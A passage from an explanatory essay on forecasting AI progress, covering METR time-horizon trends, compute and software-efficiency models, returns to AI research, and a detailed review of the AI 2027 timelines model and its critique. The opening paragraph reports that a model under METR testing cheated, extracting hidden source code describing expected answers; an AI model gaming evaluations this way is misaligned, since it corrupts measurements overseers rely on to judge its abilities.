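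Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether the trend has bent.

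### Why early data reveal little about a ceiling

Suppose two logistic curves both start at a horizon of 6 minutes and initially double every 4 months, but one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

| Months | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.79 hours | 0.80 hours |
| 24 | 6.0 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 36 | 34 hours | 49 hours |
| 48 | 80 hours | 291 hours |
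| 60 | 97 hours | 766 hours |

After two years and almost six doublings, the curves differ by about 6%, even though one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. The gap doesn't reach a factor of two, METR's usual error for a single system, until month 41, just after the lower curve passes its inflection point.

This follows from the growth-rate formula above. When the horizon is 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than at the start. At 10% of the ceiling, a doubling time of 4 months has lengthened to about 4.4 months. Measurement errors on one or two systems could hide a change that small or create the appearance of one. The slowdown becomes obvious only when the horizon is a large fraction of the ceiling.

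A tenfold higher ceiling also delays the inflection by just 3.3 doublings, or 13 months in this example. Someone who is confident that growth will level off, but doesn't know the ceiling to within a factor of ten, can't predict to within a year when the curve will reach half its ceiling. Evidence about a ceiling has to come mostly from outside the curve, such as a known limit on chips or training data.

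### How long an acceleration takes to detect

A gradual acceleration is also hard to see at first. Li and colleagues calculate how many observations are needed in an idealised case. In their model, improvements to AI software, which they call ideas, arrive at random times. Either the average rate of arrival stays constant, or it rises by the same small proportion after every idea. An observer records the waiting times between the first n ideas and then decides which of the two is true. When the steps are small, the number of ideas needed is approximately

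n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ is the increase in the natural logarithm of the rate after each idea, and z depends on the acceptable chance of error. For a 5% chance, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.2. The observer then needs about 69 ideas if each raises the rate by 1%, and about 320 if each raises it by 0.1%. A step one-tenth as large therefore requires only 4.6 times as many ideas.

The two-thirds power arises because watching for longer both enlarges the effect and reduces the random error. After n ideas, the rate has risen by about nℓ, and the random error in an average of n waiting times is proportional to 1/√n. The strength of the evidence depends on the effect divided by the error, so it is proportional to ℓ × n^(3/2). To keep that strength fixed, n must be proportional to ℓ^(−2/3).

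At their illustrative growth rates, if each idea improves the software by 1%, the observer needs about 129 ideas, which take roughly six and a half months to arrive. By then the software is 3.6 times as good as at the start, and the model is about 40% of the way to the date when growth becomes infinite. If the same progress comes in steps of 10%, the observer needs only 29 ideas, but they take nearly 11 months to arrive. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are not forecasts of AI development.

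Unlike any real observer, theirs sees every useful idea and when it arrived, and knows both the original rate and the exact size of the possible step. Real observers see model releases, papers and benchmark scores, and they also have to estimate the original rate. A rough calculation suggests that estimating it from the same data would raise the number of ideas needed by about 60%.

METR's investigators at Anthropic came closer to the ideal than most. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to results for unreleased models and to internal data on training and computing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate was uncertain partly because growth from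 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make it a poor baseline. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that Anthropic started behind its rivals, so some of its acceleration was catching up and did not speed up the frontier. If a speedup of 1.3 applied to the industry's time horizons, a four-month doubling time would fall to about three months, so the next two doublings would take about six months. With a speedup of 3, they would take less than three months.

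## Deriving the curve from compute, labour and automation

A line fitted to release dates can show that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025, but not why. More chips, more researchers and AI systems that do research would all make the line steeper, but their effects over the next five years would be very different. Some forecasters therefore model these causes directly. They predict how much computing power and research labour developers will have, then calculate the curve using equations for how those inputs turn into better AI.

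### Effective compute

Most of these models use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the chips, effective compute doubles for the same hardware.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), splits the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on computing grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold growth a year. On these figures, software accounts for about 45% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, close to the half of recent progress that Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes came from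 software.

The software factor is very uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates, including threefold a year and the tenfold from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Using tenfold instead of threefold makes effective compute 37 times as large after three years. The estimates differ partly because nobody observes software efficiency directly. Researchers usually work out how much of the improvement in AI extra compute can explain and credit software with the rest, so a mistake about compute also distorts the software estimate.

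### How research effort becomes better software

The derivation next needs an equation for how fast software improves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take theirs from the economics of innovation. The 22 authors include academics as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

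growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, doubling the quality of the software halves its growth rate. Steady progress therefore requires ever more effort. If effort grows at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate of software quality settles at λ/β times that rate. Quality then grows exponentially for as long as effort keeps growing at the same rate.

Full automation changes the equation because research effort then comes from the software itself. Twice as efficient an AI researcher means twice as many of them on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

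growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Everything now depends on r, the ratio λ/β. (This is not the r of the earlier curve formulas, which was the ratio of each doubling time to the one before.) If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so growth speeds up as software improves and the curve is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, the curve is exponential. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

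Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39 and the exponent 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For progress to become ten times as fast, software has to double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 = 8.5 times, which makes it about 370 times as good. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all 8.5 take about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

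The next table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months and varies r.

| r | Length of each doubling | Software 1,000 times as good | Progress ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 21% longer than the last | 122 months | Never |
| 1 | Same as the last | 45 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 26 months | 31 months |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 18 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 10 months | 9 months |

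### How well anyone knows r

The evidence doesn't rule out any row of the table. The values Chan and colleagues use are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research, from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three subfields.

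In a period of steady growth, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or 1.58. If effort triples too, r is 1. The estimate of r depends heavily on how researchers count effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the distinct people who had published in a field. Their estimate would be wrong if they defined the field too narrowly, leaving out people in neighbouring fields who contributed ideas and whose numbers grew at a different rate.

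It is also unclear what A should measure. Existing estimates use the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. Better software can also let AI systems do new tasks instead of reducing the compute they need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of improvement separately. In that model, whether growth accelerates indefinitely depends on the smaller of the two returns. If efficiency alone has a return of 1.39 but AI systems take over the remaining human tasks too slowly, giving a return of 0.8, growth does not accelerate indefinitely.

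Uncertainty about r also makes an average date useless. The time to infinity is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (r − 1), so it grows without limit as r approaches 1 from above. Li and colleagues prove that if a forecaster thinks r could be arbitrarily close to 1, the expected time to infinity is itself infinite, even if the forecaster is certain that r is above 1. The median is still finite, so a forecaster should report that instead.

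The equation leaves out several obstacles, including researchers' need for compute to test their ideas. Tom Davidson of Forethought examines this need in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Under one common economic formula, with a moderate setting for how much researchers depend on experiments, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would allow the tenfold speedup in the worked case, but not infinite growth. The equation also leaves out delays between rounds of improvement, such as training runs, which can currently take three months or more. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such delays rule out infinite growth unless they shrink rapidly towards zero.

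### From Cotra's report to smaller models

Cotra's 2020 report is an early version of this approach. It used a brain-based threshold and projected effective compute without any feedback from AI to research. Software progress turned out to be far faster than the report assumed. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, while a threefold improvement each year halves it every seven and a half months.

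Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added a feedback loop in which AI systems perform more research tasks as effective compute grows, making effective compute grow faster. Public figures that resemble the model's input, the share of research tasks that AI can do, are very recent. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic rated its own work, and the share of work that AI completed is not the same as the share of tasks that it can do.

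Epoch AI's GATE model also includes the wider economy, where AI raises output and the extra output funds more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and three economists show that this kind of economic loop and the research loop can together produce faster-than-exponential growth, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. So far the economic loop looks weak outside the AI industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Within the industry, revenue has roughly tripled each year, but much of the spending still depends on investors' expectations.

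These comparisons are piecemeal. Sarma and colleagues call for independent researchers to compare the predictions of compute-based models systematically with what happens. They report that these models' central estimates for human-level AI now fall in the 2030s.

### A model with eight parameters

Later models have become more detailed. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa thought that it was too sensitive to the one that controls how fast time horizons accelerate. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note from February 2026, he uses eight parameters and leaves time horizons out. The model has two equations:

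dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (H ÷ (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers and C is the amount of compute. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute. AI can do a share f of the research tasks, and the human researchers work only on the rest. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many researchers, and if it does 99%, each gets 100 times as many.

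In the second equation, f rises with effective compute, C × S, along a logistic curve, like METR's curve for success on tasks of different lengths. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further gains automate the rest. The share f approaches 100% but never reaches it.

| Input | Range or assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
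| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| How fast ideas get harder to find (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Combined return to labour and compute (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of that return | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; growth then slows from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

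Kwa calls these educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. He draws each uncertain value independently from its range, runs the model many times and records when f passes 99%. His summary puts the median date in late 2032, but a later passage in the same note puts it in mid-2032. He also expects research output to be 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035.

The slowness of automation, 1/v, is one of the two parameters that matter most. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range. For the share to reach 99%, effective compute has to grow about 2,000-fold if 1/v is 1.5, and 2 billion-fold if it is 4.2. If software kept improving fivefold a year and compute kept growing 2.6-fold, effective compute would grow 13-fold a year. Automation would then reach 99% around the start of 2029 with a 1/v of 1.5, and in spring 2034 with a 1/v of 4.2. In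 the full model, the growth rate changes over time because automation speeds up research while compute growth slows and ideas get harder to find.

The other influential parameter is β. A β of 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and a 1/v above 3.6 moves it into 2036. Kwa says only a combination of slow automation and a high β would push the date beyond 2036. Labour's share of the return has little effect, because labour and compute both grow so quickly that shifting weight between them barely changes the result.

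With middle values for the exponents, α is about 0.21, so going from 37.5% to 99% automation raises the pace of software research only 2.4-fold, even though each remaining task gets about 62 times as many people. Much of the growth in research output comes from compute.

Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His simulations can't establish this, because every run assumes that automation follows the same logistic curve all the way to 99%. None of them includes the possibility that the last tenth of research tasks is much harder to automate than the first nine-tenths would suggest. Kwa puts little weight on the exact dates, partly because he spent only about 15 hours on the model.

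A held-out test could check the model, but Kwa thinks one is probably not feasible. The model mainly describes automation, and AI automated very little AI research before 2025. A model that ignored automation might fit those earlier years just as well.

### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the opposite extreme, in which experiments limit research and labour does not. They use the same research equation, but E is now the compute that developers spend on experiments. As before, software efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. They also assume that the time horizon is a power of effective compute, with exponent γ. If compute for training and for experiments grow together, the result is

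growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the effect of better software. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. This gives some theoretical support to the crude estimates that treat the horizon as a fixed power of compute.

The paper estimates γ by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in one family use much the same methods. The horizon rises roughly in a straight line with compute on a logarithmic scale, which gives a γ of about 0.45. For λ/β, it cites an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. With these two values, the horizon grows 7.7-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. However, the line flattens somewhat for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

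They then apply the formula to OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for more demanding thresholds because more of the remaining progress comes after the slowdown. For example, suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months for two years and every 8 months after that. A threshold six doublings away arrives on time, one nine doublings away a year late, and one twelve doublings away two years late.

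The shape of the relationship also matters, because if the flattening for large models is real, a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two. Including human labour matters less. With it, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The paper's baseline, which uses the trend from 2019 to 2025, is already out of date. If the horizon really doubles every 3.6 months now, it will pass a working month in 2027, before the slowdown begins, and the slowdown will delay only longer thresholds. The faster trend also tests the theory, because under the formula, cutting the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 requires compute growth to rise from, say, fourfold a year to about 15-fold. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happened, because estimates of training compute since 2024 are scarce. If compute did not grow that fast, something else sped up progress.

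### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI's own contribution to research could speed up progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon. The newest systems reportedly have horizons of about 40 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

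return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1

One unit of software progress here means multiplying efficiency by e, about 2.7, which adds about 6.5 ECI points. The return to research is assumed to be 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.15, so each ECI point gained has to raise research effort by at least 15% to produce enough extra research to gain the next point.

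The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that the newer Claude Mythos Preview makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4% per point.

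The conclusion that feedback is too weak is plausible, but it depends on an uncertain return to research. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, while effort still triples, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. Engineers' reports would then put the feedback above the threshold, with break-even at about sevenfold improvement a year. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise, and they think the effect per point is increasing.

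Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress while companies keep adding chips and staff, so the roughly doubled pace that METR's investigators found at Anthropic is compatible with the 9% figure. This evidence alone does not justify extending that doubled pace as a hyperbola.

Feedback above the threshold might not last either. If AI can help to reduce only half of the compute needed for training, then even eliminating that half would only double total efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also distinguish the narrow skills that help with AI research from the broader ones that other work requires. AI systems could improve rapidly at optimising code but slowly at tasks where success is hard to check.

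### Causes that grew together

Input models attribute a change in the trend's growth rate to a cause. In a chip shortage, the compute-based model predicts slower growth in time horizons, while the full-automation equation predicts no direct change because it omits compute. A forecaster can state which mechanism they believe and what would change their mind.

Past data can't show which mechanism is right, because compute, staff and software efficiency all grew quickly at the same time. In an example based on Cunningham and colleagues' appendix, software efficiency A and training compute T both rise from 1 to 100. In one model, capability is A × T. In the other, it is T × T whenever A is larger than T, because the better algorithms only help in larger training runs. Both models give 10,000, so they fit the data equally well. If compute then stays at 100 while AI researchers raise software efficiency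 another hundredfold, capability rises to a million in the first model and stays at 10,000 in the second.

The same ambiguity affects r. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, the return to labour and compute together is 0.9 ÷ 0.65 = 1.38, almost exactly the value that Chan and colleagues use for labour alone. The return to labour alone in Kwa's model is only 0.33. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI that show a similar gap, with a return of 0.95 for the two together and 0.64 for labour alone. If part of past progress came from compute, automating the labour might not be enough for an explosion. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in compute would bias r upwards. They also list errors that would bias it downwards, such as the omission from most estimates of improvements made after initial training.

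More observations of the same kind may not help. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that people with different assumptions about how AI research works can interpret the same new data differently. Experiments would be more useful because they change one input at a time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expect little extra progress from twice the researchers with the same compute, an r of 1.39 for labour alone is probably too high.

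## Examining a published model: AI 2027 and its successor

The idea that AI speeds up its own development is also central to the forecast behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives in 2027. The model adds a research feedback loop to an extrapolation of METR's time horizon. It is a good model to examine because the AI Futures Project published the code, a critic went through the model in detail, and the project replied at length.

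*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses the model to predict when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could then run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

### The April 2025 model

The simpler of the two methods extends the time horizon in six steps:

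1. Start from 15 minutes, METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median is 10 working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median is a month and a half.
3. Draw a doubling time at random, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9.
4. Draw the type of curve. Lifland gives 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures are 50%, 40% and 10%.
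5. Add about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models in house than they release.
6. Shorten the wait to allow for AI's help with research.

Lifland thought that six months would be enough on real work, but raised the bar for a programmer to ten working years because METR's tasks are tidier than a company's projects and METR's human testers are slower than experts who know the code.

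Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years (20,000 hours) takes 16.3 doublings. At the median doubling time, these doublings take 73 months on the exponential curve, 37 on the superexponential curve and 168 on the slowing curve, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

The last step accounts for AI speeding up AI research, which shortens these times considerably. AI 2027 assumes that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more compute. In Lifland's median case, AI already makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. In the published code, the speedup rises exponentially between those two values and is about 3.1 at the halfway point. Progress from compute does not speed up, so total progress at that point is about twice as fast as in 2024. Over the whole path, this cuts 41 months of superexponential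 progress, including the four months for speed and cost, to about 21. The same speedup applies to the exponential case, so it is also faster than exponential in calendar time.

Lifland's simulations put the median in August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

He preferred the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI systems will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and the real job. One gap is working without tests that show whether the code is right. Lifland's median for closing it was 6 months, Jurkovic's was 3, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch said 18. Using this method, Lifland reached a median of 2028, Jurkovic 2027 and FutureSearch 2032, a range of five years.

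### A starting point that hardly matters

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that, oddly, the time until the superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon does not depend on today's horizon. By the finite-sum formula, that time is the first doubling time divided by the shrinkage, or 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Starting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029.

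The published median inputs confirm the point. The next table changes only the starting horizon and leaves out AI's help with research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 10 working years | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 minute | 20.2 | 91 months | 40 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

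If AI systems start out 60 billion times worse, the superhuman coder arrives eight months later on the superexponential curve and more than 13 years later on the exponential. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many of the runs do not use the superexponential curve.

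The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers this objection by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the systems already are. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon, and each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, then the doubling time at a one-second horizon was 12.7 months. A forecast starting from one second would take almost seven years to reach 15 minutes, and only then begin the 37 months in the table.

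This answers the nanosecond example well, but it does not help with ordinary measurement error, where a forecaster may have the right doubling time but the wrong level. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were half of METR's figure, the exponential forecast would move by 4.5 months and the superexponential one by 25 days. The date on the superexponential curve therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling time and the 10% shrinkage, and the level has almost no influence even though it is the best-measured input.

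### Where the 10% came from

The original model fixed this value at 10% in every superexponential run. Using 5% instead lengthens the 37 months to 51, and using 15% shortens them to 28. titotal found very little evidence behind the choice of 10%.

AI 2027 originally took it as a sign of superexponential growth that companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them. This evidence points the other way, because shrinking delays make progress look faster than it was. Suppose a company trains two models a year apart, and releases the first seven months after training and the second one month after. The releases are only six months apart, so a chart of release dates makes progress look twice as fast as it was. The argument has since been withdrawn.

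They had also cited the faster growth in METR's horizons since 2024. That was weak support for this curve, since the speed-up could equally have been a one-off gain or a switch to a faster exponential. The authors now agree and rely mainly on conceptual arguments.

One of these is that long tasks have many skills in common. A one-minute task mostly tests specialised knowledge, which varies from task to task. A task that takes years depends more on planning, breaking the work into parts and noticing mistakes, and those skills carry over from one long project to another. An AI system that improves at them should therefore improve at many long tasks at once. The objection in the critique is that short tasks come with far more worked examples to learn from. An amateur can finish a week's job by following tutorials, but a year's job needs someone with experience. If AI systems depend heavily on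 examples, long tasks could be harder for them than the argument implies.

The other is the infinite-horizon argument. The AI Futures Project makes it more precise by giving the AI a time limit equal to the time a typical programmer at the company would take. Lifland imagines human coders sped up a hundredfold, who could make 100 attempts within that limit. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds.

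This partly answers the objection that people fail at most very long projects, but only if the coders can recognise a success and the attempts are independent. If people fail at a project because nobody knows how to do it, all 100 attempts may fail for the same reason.

Lifland also tested his intuitions by estimating how hard different doublings would be, without first working out what his answers meant for the curve. When he compared going from one hour to four hours with going from one week to four weeks, his estimates implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. When he compared weeks with years, they implied 30%. At 30%, going from one year to four years takes about 13% as much progress as going from one week to four weeks.

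He describes this as weak evidence, but thinks it matters because there is so little other evidence. It supports some acceleration if one trusts his experience of coding projects. It also counts against the curve he used, which assumes a constant percentage, because the percentage here is 7% at one length and 30% at another. The authors tried other formulas but found none as simple that matched his intuitions better. They now think they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%.

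### Running the model backwards

Critics can also test a growth model by running it backwards and comparing the result with what happened. When titotal did this with the simulation, the multiplier for AI's effect on research speed fell to about 0.6 in 2022. Taken literally, this means AI tools made researchers much slower than they would have been without them. The model also implied that total progress had sped up by 66% since 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

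With research feedback included, the superexponential curve was far from METR's older measurements. The exponential curve was closer, but still not a good match.

Much of this came from a bug. The model was supposed to increase the part of the multiplier above 1 exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied the exponential to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway along, AI should have been multiplying the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Correcting the formula adds about five months to the forecast in the median superexponential case and about ten months in the exponential case. The authors report that the overall median moved nine months later.

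The correction also stops the multiplier from falling below 1 for past dates, and the superexponential curve then matches the older horizons much better. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this was partly luck, since nobody had checked the curve against past data before publication. The exponential curve fits the oldest data worse after the correction, which is unsurprising because its doubling time is 4.5 months and the long-run average was seven months.

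The authors give these comparisons limited weight because METR's series is short and combines several sets of tasks. It would be unreasonable to reject a curve for missing GPT-3 by a factor of three. But a model in which AI tools slow research by 40% has a more basic problem, and plotting the model's output for past dates is enough to reveal it.

### Six stories and an unused curve

Other curves would have fitted the data even if the authors had fixed the bug before publishing. titotal drew six defensible ones, without endorsing any, and recorded when each reached the two authors' thresholds.

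| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential, with research feedback | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a 10-hour ceiling | Never | Never |

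The first curve leaves out the oldest systems, and the third rests on the assumption that growth permanently changed pace in 2024. Each choice has a plausible justification, but the forecast date depends more on that justification than on the measurements. The AI Futures Project agrees with this part of the critique.

The dates that the first two curves gave for reaching Jurkovic's threshold have since proved too early. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the company's research tasks that take four to eight hours, so a system that completes 80% of tasks lasting a month and a half was not close. The other four curves could still be right, although growth since 2024 has been much faster than METR's long-run exponential.

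The critic also found that the simulation did not use the curve fitting from the second method. The write-up fitted a logistic to RE-Bench scores with a guessed ceiling of about 2.0, above the level of the best humans. When the critic estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out close to the current score, which would mean that AI systems never match the best humans. People had already scored higher, so it is reasonable to reject that result, but then the ceiling comes from judgement and not from the fit.

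The code used a range for the saturation date that each forecaster had entered by hand, not the fitted curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The authors say the fit informed these ranges. The write-up did list the ranges, which the critic at first missed, but a reader who saw the chart could easily have thought the benchmark data determined the forecast. The authors now agree that the RE-Bench step had little purpose.

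### Whether an imperfect model is worth publishing

The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting all the problems they raised, along with a few more that the authors found, moved Lifland's median on the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The critic and Lifland still disagree about what such a model is good for. The critic thinks people should not base life decisions on a model unless it has strong theory or a good record on past data, and advises plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people can't avoid making some assumption about timing. Law school, for example, costs a lot now and its benefits are spread over a career, so the decision to go depends on when AI might change that career. Someone who enrols without estimating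 a date has in effect assumed that it is far away.

He also argues that published models improve because other people can find their mistakes. For example, correcting a few important inputs to Tom Davidson's takeoff model moved its median from around 2040 to around 2030.

This is a convincing case for publishing the model but a weaker one for acting on its output. The critique supports publishing, since nobody could have found the bug in an unstated intuition. But someone who turned down law school because of the 55% figure would have relied partly on a coding error. A 30% chance might still be enough reason to turn it down, but the model was not reliable enough to settle a decision that would be right at 55% and wrong at 30%.

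A commenter on the reply, who works on AI safety, thought it more likely than not that AI systems need at least one more breakthrough before they can handle long projects. The model doesn't account for the time spent waiting for one. Even if the chance that a breakthrough is needed were exactly 50%, the true chance of success by the model's median date would be somewhere between 25% and 50%, depending on how soon the breakthrough came. None of the corrections above addresses this, because they all keep the assumption that existing trends continue.

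### The AI Futures Model and its factor d

The AI Futures Project replaced both methods in December 2025 with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It starts in 2012, so users can compare its curves with the past. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading project's whole coding staff. It then models how "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments, improves until an AI makes human researchers obsolete. The last stage covers the path from there to superintelligence.

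The later stages are less explosive than in the 2027 scenario. In Lifland's median case, if research taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

The automated coder's date still depends on METR's time horizon, which grows with effective compute. The April 2025 model did in substance the same thing by using months of progress at the 2024 pace. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes τ orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, the second takes d × τ, the third d² × τ, and so on, where d is the doubling-difficulty factor. This factor plays the same role as the fixed ratio between doubling times in the earlier curve formulas, so the 10% shrinkage in the April 2025 model corresponds to a d of 0.9.

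Because the horizon depends on effective compute, the forecast moves later if effective compute grows more slowly. If τ is 0.4 and d is 0.92 (Lifland's median), the horizon becomes infinite after effective compute grows by 0.4 ÷ 0.08 = 5 orders of magnitude. That takes five years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and ten years if it grows about threefold a year. The April 2025 model also allowed for a slowdown, but more crudely, by halving the growth rate of compute from 2029.

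The date remains very sensitive to d. The next table shows why, using the April 2025 medians and again leaving out research feedback.

| d | Months to 250 hours (Jurkovic's threshold) | Months to 20,000 hours (Lifland's threshold) |
|---|---|---|
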